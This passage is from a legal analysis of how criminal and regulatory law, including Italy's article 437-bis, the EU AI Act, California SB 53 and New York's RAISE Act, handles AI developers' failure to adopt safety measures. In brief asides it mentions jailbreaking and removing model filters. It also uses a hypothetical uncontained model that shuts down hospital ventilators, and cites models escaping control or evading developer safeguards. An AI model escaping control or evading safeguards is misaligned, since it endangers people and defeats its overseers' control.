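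One drawback is that some victims would get no redress for their injuries. Another is that lawmakers have to decide how much risk to permit before AI and its dangers have become familiar. When the BGH set the alcohol limit, it had driving trials and accident statistics. For AI, much of the detail will come from technical standards that industry helps to write, and Sachoulidou notes the concern that these may be written to keep companies' costs down rather than to protect the public.

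Canato (2025) explains in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that "permissible risk" can mean any dangerous activity that society accepts, or only the danger that remains after every possible precaution. A developer running a capable model without safeguards could appeal to the first meaning by arguing that society has accepted AI, but not to the second, because the developer has not taken those precautions.

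### An offence of releasing an unsafe system

The new offence would punish the lack of care directly. Sachoulidou describes it as creating or maintaining "a functional source of danger" by releasing an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and insufficient safeguards. This would be abstract endangerment, so the maker of the hospital's dosing system would be guilty as soon as it released the system in that state. If a patient later died, the court would not have to trace the overdose to a particular mistake.

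Sachoulidou presents permissible risk and the new offence as two imperfect solutions, but they complement each other. Both need the same standard of care, with permissible risk protecting developers who meet it and the offence punishing those who don't.

Sachoulidou credits the idea to a 2018 book chapter by Hilgendorf and to an encyclopaedia entry that Sachoulidou wrote with Kaiafa-Gbandi and Nikolaos Chatzinikolaou. Sachoulidou cites other well-known contributors to the debate on different points. These include a 2016 article on self-driving cars by Gless, Silverman and Weigend, cited on causation and on why robots are not suitable targets for punishment, and Beck, cited on intention and on how much risk a society should tolerate. The offence therefore has less support than the size of the debate might suggest. Even its supporters have doubts. Sachoulidou warns about over-criminalisation,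 drawing on a report on Greek law written with Kaiafa-Gbandi and Dafni Lima.

The first objection concerns innovation. Sachoulidou fears that the offence might hold back the development of learning abilities, which let a system improve over time. This would be a strong argument against banning learning systems altogether, but developers lose much less if they can still release them with safeguards and can tell in advance which safeguards are sufficient. If they can't tell, careful developers may keep useful products off the market while careless ones risk releasing theirs.

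The over-criminalisation objection is that a state should use criminal law only to supplement milder measures such as fines and compensation. The strength of this objection depends on which systems the offence covers. Prison would be easier to justify for releasing a system that could kill thousands of people than for releasing a faulty film recommender.

The proposed wording is unsuited to this purpose because it depends on whether a system learns rather than on whether it has dangerous abilities. It might cover a film recommender that never stops learning, but might not cover a model that can help someone make a virus if its developer fixed the weights before release. The article also assumes that AI will remain "narrow" for the foreseeable future, meaning that each system can do only one or a few specific tasks. That assumption no longer holds, because general-purpose models now exist.

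Some Italian scholars would instead base liability on written duties. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, reports that Consulich, Fiorinelli and Fragasso suggest punishing people who intentionally or recklessly omit prescribed safety measures, for example by breaching transparency duties or failing to give the authorities required information. A court would compare what the company did with what the law required, and would not have to decide which safeguards were sufficient. Italy's new offence takes a similar approach.

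Panattoni is cautious about these suggestions because companies might cut back their activities for fear of severe punishment, the offence would have to fit with administrative penalties for the same breach, and there was not yet a standard of care for generative AI. But Panattoni thinks excluding criminal law completely would be a mistake, because civil claims depend on private citizens to bring them and some harms to the public have no individual victim.

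Panattoni leans towards making companies criminally liable when serious harm results from their intentional or reckless failure to meet the required standard of care. This avoids the need to find one guilty engineer, but companies would become liable only after the harm had occurred.

### Who should legislate?

National parliaments are the obvious candidates to write the offence, because it may require changing the general rules of criminal law, which differ between countries. But Sachoulidou worries that most EU member states do not produce AI systems and probably lack the knowledge to write it.

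The EU has expertise in regulating AI but only limited power to create crimes. Under Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can set minimum rules for certain serious cross-border crimes. It can also require criminal penalties where they are essential for enforcing a policy it has already harmonised. On a cautious reading, this second power requires evidence that enforcement is seriously failing without criminal penalties. Sachoulidou thought it too early to say this of most AI systems, with self-driving cars as a possible exception. The EU's AI Act had entered into force only in August 2024, so there was little enforcement to judge.

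The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, tried a broader approach. It asked its European Committee on Crime Problems to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability by the end of 2025. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez wrote their paper for this committee as independent experts, so it does not represent the organisation's position.

Some of the paper's options come close to endangerment offences. States could punish people for designing, training or deploying AI systems in breach of duties under the Council of Europe's AI convention. But the examples mainly concern discrimination, transparency, copyright and privacy. The convention's duties are also broad, and a criminal offence would need more exact ones, since the paper calls for clear legislation.

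A more precise example in the paper is failing to update an AI system after recognising a flaw that puts critical infrastructure at risk. This resembles the German gun-storage offence because the person knows of the danger and fails to take a specific precaution. The paper also considers an offence of distributing "Dark AI", systems built for purposes such as hacking. That is closer to a preparation offence, and it would not cover a general-purpose model released for ordinary use. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez advise states to consider focusing on the most serious crimes or on high-risk systems, and perhaps exempting technology with both civilian and harmful uses.

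The wider project then stalled. In June 2025 the Council of Europe (2025) extended the deadline, citing limited staff and money among other reasons. In November, according to the criminal-law journal eucrim, the committee was still urging some states to contribute to a study of their existing law. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026) records that on 18 December 2025 the committee's working group concluded that the subject was too broad for a general legal instrument. The group narrowed its work to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video. In February 2026 a majority confirmed that the result should be a non-binding recommendation. The group discussed a first draft in May and planned to review a revised one in October.

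According to Peralta Gutiérrez (2026), in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*, half of the states that answered the questionnaire reported court cases or investigations involving AI. Almost 80 per cent of the reported offences concerned sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. These figures help to explain the choice, since it makes sense for states to start with crimes that the police already see. But a survey of past cases misses dangers that have not yet led to cases, so it provides little evidence about whether an endangerment offence is needed.

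### Liability without fault, or without criminal law

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes removing the need to prove fault (intention or negligence). Krook is concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent could commit a crime by hiring people online who each do a small part without knowing the plan.

Krook works through five situations, mainly under English law, and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would be liable. Of the 20 answers, only one is a clear yes, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party would probably escape liability. This count overstates the gap in liability, because at least four of the nine negative answers concern the agent itself, which the law can't punish, and another party may still be liable in the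 same situation. But the results suggest that developers face little risk of liability. Krook thinks a conviction is unlikely if the user is unknown or belongs to a group, and very unlikely if many agents acted together.

Developers could also defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted professional practice. English law generally treats this as an answer to negligence, provided the practice has a logical basis. If the whole industry relies on weak safeguards, a prosecutor would have to show that relying on them was illogical.

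Krook therefore proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to society that can build up, spread and become irreversible. The proposal is modelled on chemical manufacturing, where companies can be strictly liable if their chemicals get into the air or water. Strict liability encourages vigilance, but Krook admits that a developer who had done everything possible could still be guilty, because even after more than twenty years of research, users can "jailbreak" AI models, or get around their safeguards.

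It is unclear how early this offence would apply. The comparison with chemicals suggests that an agent would first have to escape control, but a law against causing systemic risks might apply sooner. If so, the prosecution would not have to prove harm or fault. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez consider strict criminal liability disproportionate, and it would conflict with Germany's constitutional principle of no punishment without fault.

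Krook's second suggestion avoids this conflict. It uses an Australian doctrine called "systems intentionality", under which courts can infer a company's state of mind from its policies, practices and systems. A developer with a poor safety culture and no process for testing its products could then count as reckless, even if no single employee was. This is the more promising of the two ideas because it deals with the problem of many hands while still requiring fault.

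Canato would move most cases out of the criminal courts, keeping criminal law for clear cases of negligence. Criminal proceedings are slow, and with so many people involved in an AI system, it is often impossible to prove anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In other cases, organisations that breach safety standards would face strict non-criminal liability for harm from their AI systems, even without proof that the breach caused the harm.

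Canato combines this with restorative justice, in which victims, developers and regulators discuss what went wrong and how to repair it. A victim might receive an explanation, a public apology and a commitment to fix the system. Canato thinks restorative justice can be useful even when the developer followed best practice, so it could help victims who have no redress because the risk was permissible. It is much less useful before an accident, when there is no victim to meet, and an apology could do little to repair a disaster that killed thousands of people.

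### What the proposals leave open

| Proposal | What triggers liability | Must harm follow? | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release offence described by Sachoulidou | Releasing a learning system without sufficient safeguards | No | Not specified |
| Limited negligence liability, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez | Falling short of state-of-the-art standards or reasonable risk control | Yes | Negligence |
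| Omission offences reported by Panattoni | Leaving out prescribed safety measures | No | Intention or recklessness |
| Company liability favoured by Panattoni | Failing to meet the required standard of care | Yes | Intention or recklessness |
| Strict liability offence, Krook | Developing agents that cause systemic risks | Unclear | None |
| Non-criminal liability, Canato | Breaching safety standards | Yes, but without proof that the breach caused it | None |

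The authors agree that the law should hold people and companies responsible, not the machine, and that negligence is hard to prove when an AI system behaves unpredictably. Apart from Krook's strict liability offence, every proposal in the table relies on a standard of care that someone else still has to write. None defines how capable a system must be before the offence applies, or lists the safeguards it must have. Sachoulidou also does not say who would be guilty if a company released an unsafe system. It could be the engineer who warned against the release, the manager who approved it or the company itself.

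Internal use receives little attention, perhaps because a self-driving car endangers the public only once it is on the road. A company that ran a dangerous model only on its own servers would not have released it, even though the model might escape or an employee might steal the weights.

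## How does Italy's 2026 offence of omitting AI safety measures work?

Under article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code, in force since 30 September 2026, anyone who leaves a prescribed safety measure out of a high-risk AI system can go to prison if the omission puts people in danger. As in the suggestion that Panattoni reports from Consulich, Fiorinelli and Fragasso, guilt depends on duties found in other rules, but the prosecution must also prove that the breach created a danger.

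### From the delegation to the final text

The Italian parliament left the drafting of the offence to the government. Under article 76 of the constitution, parliament may delegate lawmaking only for a limited time and on defined subjects, and it must set guiding criteria. Article 24 of Law 132, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), sets the criteria for this offence. Paragraph 5(b) required the government to create offences of failing to adopt safety measures for AI systems. The offences could be intentional or negligent, but they had to include concrete danger as an element.

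The Council of Ministers approved a first draft of the decree on 10 June 2026, sent it to parliament for an opinion two weeks later, and approved a revised text on 4 August. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September and took effect fifteen days later. The decree also regulates police use of facial recognition and makes it easier to claim damages for harm from AI systems.

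The penalties changed between the June draft and the final text. The table compares the draft penalties, from Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), with the final ones, from NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

| Conduct | Who or what is in danger | June draft | Final text |
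|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting a measure | An individual's life or safety | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omitting a measure | Public safety | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omitting a measure | State security | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Altering a system | An individual's life or safety | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Altering a system | Public safety | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Altering a system | State security | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |

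The final text treats danger to the public more leniently than the draft did. A developer whose system nearly poisons a city now faces the same sentencing range as one whose system nearly kills a single patient, unless the incident also threatens the security of the State. That is hard to justify in a part of the Code devoted to crimes against public safety. A judge can still give the first developer a longer sentence than the second, but no more than five years.

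### Who has to do what

The final text covers designing, training and producing AI systems and placing them on the market, according to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia*. The government drafted the offence to reach everyone in the supply chain who has duties under the EU's AI Act. These include providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, as well as importers, distributors and professional users.

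The June draft put professional users on the same list as developers. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, reports that the text approved in August has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally fail to adopt human-oversight measures. The change makes sense, because a hospital that buys a dosing system can't redesign it but can have a pharmacist check the doses. The word "intentionally" suggests that a hospital manager who carelessly leaves a gap in the rota would not be liable. The offence does not cover people who use AI privately.

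For developers, the missing precaution can be a technical measure or human oversight. The offence covers both safety and security, which Italian expresses with one word, *sicurezza*. In the June draft, the technical measures are those "prescribed" for high-risk systems and "suitable" for preventing malfunctions or alterations. A cut-off that stops a faulty machine qualifies, and so does protection against hackers. A company that forgets to file a document with the authorities breaks a rule but does not commit a crime under article 437-bis, because filing the document would not have prevented a malfunction.

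The prosecution still has to identify the person within a company who should have adopted the measure. If an engineer asks for a cut-off and a manager refuses, the engineer has a much better defence than the manager.

### Which systems are high-risk?

The Criminal Code does not define a high-risk system, so courts have to look to the AI Act. The government's explanatory report traces the term to article 3 of the Act, which contains most of its definitions, but the test is actually in article 6, as Rinaldini recognises. A system can meet it in either of these ways:

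- The system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. Some medical software is an example.
- The system's intended use is on a list that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. A system on this list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

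Many of these uses threaten interests that article 437-bis does not protect. Rinaldini gives the example of an industrial company that uses AI to sort job applications. The system may be high-risk because it can treat applicants unfairly, but it will hardly ever endanger anyone's life, so the company's personnel manager has little to fear from the new offence. The offence will probably matter most for AI in hospitals, factories, power grids and waterworks.

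### A waterworks without a cut-off

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a city waterworks an AI system that controls how much chlorine goes into the drinking water. Safety rules require a cut-off that stops the pumps when sensor readings are implausible. The company's director ships the system without the cut-off to meet a delivery date, although an engineer has warned that a broken sensor could poison people. A year later a sensor fails and the system keeps adding chlorine. An employee who happens to be taking a sample notices the smell and closes the valve minutes before the water reaches the first homes.

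The director has probably committed the offence. The system is a safety component of critical infrastructure, the director left out a prescribed measure that would have prevented the malfunction, and only luck kept people from drinking the water. The sentence would be one to five years. If the waterworks had fitted its own cut-off before switching the system on, the director would still have broken the safety rules but would have endangered nobody, so article 437-bis would not apply.

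NT+ Diritto and Studio Cataldi's *IA* both describe the final text as requiring "a danger", without the word "concrete". The omission of that word probably makes no difference, because the danger must still result from the failure to adopt safety measures, and parliament authorised the offence only for concrete danger. A defendant convicted without proof of concrete danger could argue that the government had exceeded its powers. Italian judges will have to decide how close the harm must come, since the German near-miss test does not bind them.

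### What the offender must know

The government said that "punishability" depends on a concrete danger, which could make the danger a mere condition of punishment under article 44 of the Code. Offenders are liable when such a condition occurs, even if they didn't want it to. On that reading, the prosecution would only have to prove that the director intentionally left out the cut-off. If the danger is instead part of the offence itself, the director must also have foreseen and accepted it, as German law requires for intentional endangerment.

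Rinaldini treats the danger as part of the offence. This is the better reading, because the danger turns a breach of technical rules into a serious crime, and people should not go to prison for a danger they were not at fault for causing. This reading also fits the separate rule on gross negligence, which would be largely redundant if intention never had to extend to the danger.

Under that rule, a person who omits a measure through gross negligence is also guilty, but the penalty is reduced by a sixth to a third. Where a life was in danger, the sentence would range from about eight months to four years and two months. This is severe for negligence. Article 451 of the Code, for example, sets a maximum of one year for negligently failing to provide fire-fighting or rescue equipment.

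The government took the idea of gross negligence from the rules on medical liability. It wanted to punish only glaring breaches, because AI develops quickly and developers face overlapping national, EU and international standards. A developer who chooses one reasonable test over another should therefore not be liable, even if the choice turns out badly. A developer who runs no tests on a hospital system probably would be.

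Rinaldini supports the limit but worries about how courts will apply it. Even careful developers struggle to predict what a complex system will do, and after an accident almost any missing precaution can look obvious. If courts inferred gross negligence from the danger itself, they would in practice impose strict liability. Rinaldini points out that this would conflict with the Italian constitution's principle of personal criminal responsibility.

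### Why the prosecution must prove danger

The government modelled the structure of the new offence on article 437, which covers workplace safety, and placed it directly after that article. Article 437 punishes anyone who intentionally fails to install equipment or signs meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work, or who removes or damages them. A typical offender is a factory owner who takes the guard off a press so that it runs faster. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, or three to ten years if a disaster or accident follows.

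Article 437 does not mention danger, so the prosecution does not have to prove that a worker was actually in danger. Article 437-bis is modelled on it but does require proof of danger. The immediate reason is that the delegation left the government no choice. The explanatory report, as printed by the Senato della Repubblica, also argues on principle that criminal penalties should back up the AI rules only where life, public or individual safety, or the security of the State is at stake. Rinaldini agrees, because otherwise every technical or organisational lapse could become a crime.

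There is a good case for treating AI differently from a press. A press without a guard is obviously dangerous, and everyone knows what the guard should look like. In a new AI system, a missing measure may be vital or may duplicate another one, and requiring proof of danger helps to distinguish these cases. But the police cannot act under article 437-bis until something has nearly gone wrong. That may be acceptable for a waterworks, but it is a poor rule where the first danger might lead to an accident that nobody has a chance to stop.

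### Tampering from outside

The second paragraph of article 437-bis makes it an offence to alter how a high-risk system works, again only if danger results. The government had outsiders in mind, such as a hacker who breaks into the waterworks and changes the chlorine settings. It thought punishing a developer who fails to prevent tampering, but not the tamperer, would be illogical. The penalties are higher because the government considered active tampering more serious.

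The offence requires intention, so a security researcher who changes a setting by accident is not guilty, even if the change endangers patients. Unlike this offence, Article 437 treats removing a safety device the same as never installing it.

### The company's liability

Since 2001, Legislative Decree 231 has let Italian courts penalise a company for listed crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest or to its advantage. The new article 25-vicies adds article 437-bis to the list. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the advantage from an omission can be money saved on safety checks or staff, or an earlier launch. The waterworks supplier would fit this description because it left out the cut-off to meet a delivery date. Using an outside contractor does not automatically protect the company.

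The company can be liable even if nobody can identify the individual offender. Rinaldini considers this particularly important for AI because many people and firms may have worked on the same system. The rule eases the problem of many hands that Sachoulidou describes, but the prosecution must still prove that someone committed the offence. A company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective compliance programme. Rinaldini thinks such a programme should start with a list of every AI system the company makes or uses and whether each is high-risk.

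The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". The court sets the value of each quota between about 258 and 1,549 euros, according to the company's finances, so the fine ranges from roughly 155,000 to 1.55 million euros. That is near the top of the scale for Italian corporate offences, and the government compared it with the fines for deaths at work. A fine of this size could ruin a small supplier of medical software but would be negligible for a leading AI company. Fines under the AI Act, by comparison, can reach 7 per cent of turnover.

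Courts can also suspend or revoke permits, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, and stop it from advertising. A company that supplies hospitals could lose more from a ban on public contracts than from the fine. The government left out a ban on carrying on the business because it thought that would be disproportionate. None of the available penalties directly stops a developer from running the system that caused the danger.

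### Too vague and too early?

Picotti (2025) objected before the draft appeared that the delegation would produce new offences "without clear guiding criteria". This is a constitutional problem as well as a practical one, because the criteria are supposed to ensure that parliament decides what is a crime. The delegation did settle some important points, including that the offences require concrete danger, but it let the government choose the systems, the degree of negligence and the penalties.

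Maiello (2025) also had doubts about the drafting techniques the government might use, and asked whether heavy use of AI in hospitals could begin a new phase of "defensive medicine", in which doctors make choices to protect themselves from liability. The separate rule for professional users should reduce that danger, since a doctor who makes an honest mistake in supervising a system has not intentionally omitted human oversight.

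The maximum prison term under article 437-bis was eight years for omitting safety measures and ten years for altering a system. During the parliamentary review, critics mistakenly warned that omissions could bring up to ten years. They also objected to the timing. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027, according to *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026). Since article 437-bis already applies, a developer could face prosecution for leaving out measures that the AI Act does not yet require.

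The word "prescribed" may solve the problem, because a developer who leaves out a measure that no rule in force requires has not omitted a prescribed measure. On this reading, much of the offence has no effect until the AI Act's duties apply. It would still cover precautions that other laws already require, such as those for medical devices and machinery. Fragasso (2025) notes that the government presented Law 132 as "accompanying" the AI Act, which also suggests that the offence should not apply before the Act's duties do.

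A prosecutor could argue instead that the article requires any measure suitable for preventing the malfunction. Developers would then learn only at trial which measures they should have taken, which is a poor basis for a prison sentence. The prosecutor would also have to explain why the article includes the word "prescribed".

The government's general defence is that the offence is limited to intentional or grossly negligent omissions that involve high-risk systems and create a danger. This is a good response to the fear that ordinary mistakes will become crimes. It is less convincing on timing, because developers need to know what the law requires now, however high the threshold for punishing a breach. The government nevertheless let the offence take effect in September. Since it covers only conduct from then on, Italian courts have had little time to clarify what the law requires.

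### Are frontier models covered?

The AI Act distinguishes between general-purpose models and the systems people build with them, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Even the most capable AI model is therefore not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. A general assistant that could help a novice make a virus may not be high-risk, even though a simple program that controls a chlorine pump can be.

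The offence can still cover a frontier developer that sells a version of its model for a listed use, such as running a power grid. If a customer adapts a general assistant for that purpose instead, the AI Act normally treats the customer as the provider of the high-risk system. Prosecutors might argue that the developer trained part of that system, but the developer would reply that it trained a general-purpose model with no such use in mind. The developer would have the better argument, because Italian courts cannot extend a criminal offence by analogy.

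The gap exists even though Italian lawmakers knew about such models. The text of Law 132 reproduced by BioDiritto (2025) calls cybersecurity an "essential precondition" throughout the life of AI systems and general-purpose models, and mentions resistance to attempts to change how they behave or alter their security settings. But the law also states that it creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act. The delegation referred to AI systems in general, and the government limited the offence to high-risk ones.

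Suppose a company in Milan was running the uncontained model from the earlier example for its own software research. The model was shutting down a hospital's ventilators when a technician stopped it. The patients were in concrete danger, and the company's managers may have been grossly negligent. But the managers probably did not commit the offence in article 437-bis, because a general research tool is not a high-risk system. The hospital's ventilator software may have been a high-risk system that the model altered, but the tampering offence requires a person who intended the alteration.

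The offence also may not cover misuse, because the technical measures in the June draft have to prevent malfunctions or alterations. A model that helps a user plan an attack may be working exactly as its developer built it, so a missing filter for dangerous requests would not clearly count as a missing measure. One could argue that a user who tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards has altered how it works, but that argument is weak if the developer never added any. To cover this danger, Italy would have to extend the offence to general-purpose models above some level of capability and include measures against misuse as well as malfunction.

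## Which other AI rules act before harm occurs?

Italy's article 437-bis is unusual because it creates a crime, while most AI rules that apply before harm occurs carry administrative fines or civil penalties. The table compares rules and proposals from the European Union, California, New York and the United Kingdom. Most of their drafters were not thinking of endangerment offences, so the last column gives only the nearest match in criminal law.

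| Rule and status | Trigger | Forbidden conduct | Must danger be proved? | Maximum sanction | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 5(1)(a) and (b), in force | A system that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerability | Supplying or using it | Yes, significant harm or its reasonable likelihood | Administrative fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover | Result or aptitude offence |
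| EU AI Act, article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), since 2 December 2026 | A system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Supplying it without adequate safeguards | No, only that the output is foreseeable and reproducible | Same | Aptitude offence with a missing precaution |
| EU AI Act, article 55, in force | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Failing to test it, reduce its risks, report incidents or secure it | No | Administrative fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover | Abstract endangerment by omission |
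| California, SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A covered model | Releasing it at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | An unreasonable risk, but no near miss | Civil penalty | Aptitude offence |
| California, SB 53, in force | A large frontier developer | Failing to disclose, report or follow its own framework | No | Civil penalty of $1 million per violation | Breach of an administrative duty |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | A large developer's frontier model | Deploying it at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | An unreasonable risk, but no near miss | Civil penalty | Aptitude offence |
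| New York, RAISE Act as amended, from 1 January 2027 | A frontier developer | Failing to disclose, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | No | Civil penalty | Breach of an administrative duty |
| UK chatbot amendments, approved by the House of Lords in 2026 | A chatbot that produces certain harmful content | Developing or supplying it | No | Five years in prison | Abstract endangerment |

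The EU percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two figures is the limit.

### The EU's ban on missing safeguards

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans outright. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls them red lines in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Points (a) and (b), which the Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, ban systems that manipulate people or exploit a weakness such as age or poverty, but only if this "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. An authority therefore has to show at least that harm is likely, much as German prosecutors do for air pollution. Point (d), which bans predicting from someone's profile alone whether they will commit a crime, has no such requirement.

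In July 2026 the EU added two bans, and one way of breaking them is to leave out safeguards. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not supply such a system in either of these cases:

- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
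- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct known misuse.

Suppose a company releases a photo editor that will undress the person in any picture on request, with no filter to prevent this. The company breaks the rule on the day of release, even if no customer ever makes the request. An authority could establish the main facts by trying the request a few times with test photographs, which is almost as convenient as a breath test and far easier than proving a near miss.

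According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop developers from building systems that can generate or alter images. The preamble also lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Of all the rules in force, this one comes closest to forbidding a capable system without safeguards, though it covers only one kind of harm. It is also less definite than the grades for gun safes, because it does not specify how unlikely the material must be.

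The ban applies mainly to suppliers. Users break it only if they set out to make the forbidden material, so a customer can use the unfiltered photo editor to brighten holiday pictures. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a developer's own use of a system for its intended purpose, so the ban may also cover some systems that a company uses only internally.

The rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove the filters has probably made a significant technical modification, for which the original developer would not be liable. Under the regulation, the duty to correct known misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system, including whether it was open source. That is fair to a developer who cannot recall the weights, but also a reason to demand stronger safeguards before publication.

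Little is known yet about how authorities will apply article 5. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and a year later the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. This does not show that companies were complying, because the rules on enforcing article 5 applied only from 2 August 2026, according to a review published by the Council of the European Union.

### Europe's duties for the most capable models

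Article 5 does not cover a model that can help a novice make a virus. Article 55 may cover it, because it applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out four duties. Providers must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The last duty works as a vague storage rule for model weights.

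A provider can break these duties without putting anyone in danger. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* states that the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks them intentionally or negligently, or that refuses to hand over documents, give access to the model or carry out a measure the Commission has requested. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these measures include recalling a model, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

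The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply, and the European Commission describes it as voluntary. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs decides in advance which systemic risks it will accept. It must assess the model fully before putting it on the market and, if the risks are unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again. The fourth commitment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires the developer to decide on this basis whether to go on developing, supplying or using the model. The Code therefore contains something like a red line, but each developer chooses where to draw it.

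Signing the Code gives less protection than holding a German permit. The European Union's 2026 regulation confirms that codes of practice create no presumption that a provider has complied with the law. However, the Commission must take a provider's commitments into account when it sets a fine, and providers that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they comply.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Safety & Security Chapter expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many no longer among the most advanced. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They were right to worry about staffing, because an authority that cannot evaluate models itself has to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

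Internal use may be a larger gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Although Article 55 mentions risks from development and the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, a developer that keeps its most capable model in-house and never offers it in the EU probably owes none of these duties for that model.

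Article 437-bis relies on the EU's duties for high-risk systems, which the 2026 regulation also postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as running critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### California and New York retreat from banning releases

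California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have barred developers from releasing any of the largest and most expensive AI models if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

This ban resembled an aptitude offence, because the state would have had to show that the particular model was dangerous. The word "unreasonable" also left room for permissible risk, because good safeguards could make it reasonable to release a very capable model. The danger would have been difficult to prove. An expert can measure the fumes from a smelter, but experts disagree widely about how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

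After the veto, a working group advised the state, and in 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not ban any release. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four grounds for a civil penalty against a large frontier developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own safety framework. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

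California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which turns a company's promise into a legal duty. French endangerment law does not do this. The advantage of California's approach is that the state only has to compare what a developer promised with what it did, but the approach also gives developers a reason to promise little.

SB 53 also covers some conduct inside the company. According to the California Legislature's summary, large developers can send the state's emergency office confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can then learn about a kind of use that the EU's rules may miss.

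The reporting duty is weaker on near misses. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but some types of incident count only if they cause harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control of a model that causes injury or major property damage. It also lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The uncontained model that a technician stopped before any hospital patient died injured nobody and had no containment to evade. Its developer might therefore not have to report an incident that a German court would probably regard as concrete endangerment.

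New York went further than California for about three months. The RAISE Act, as the governor signed it on 19 December 2025, barred developers from releasing any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing (Orrick, 2026). In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called the duty to have safeguards before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

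New York then brought its law closer to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the ban on deployment and the yearly independent audit requirement. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

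The amended Act still refers to danger, but mainly to define what developers must be honest about. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

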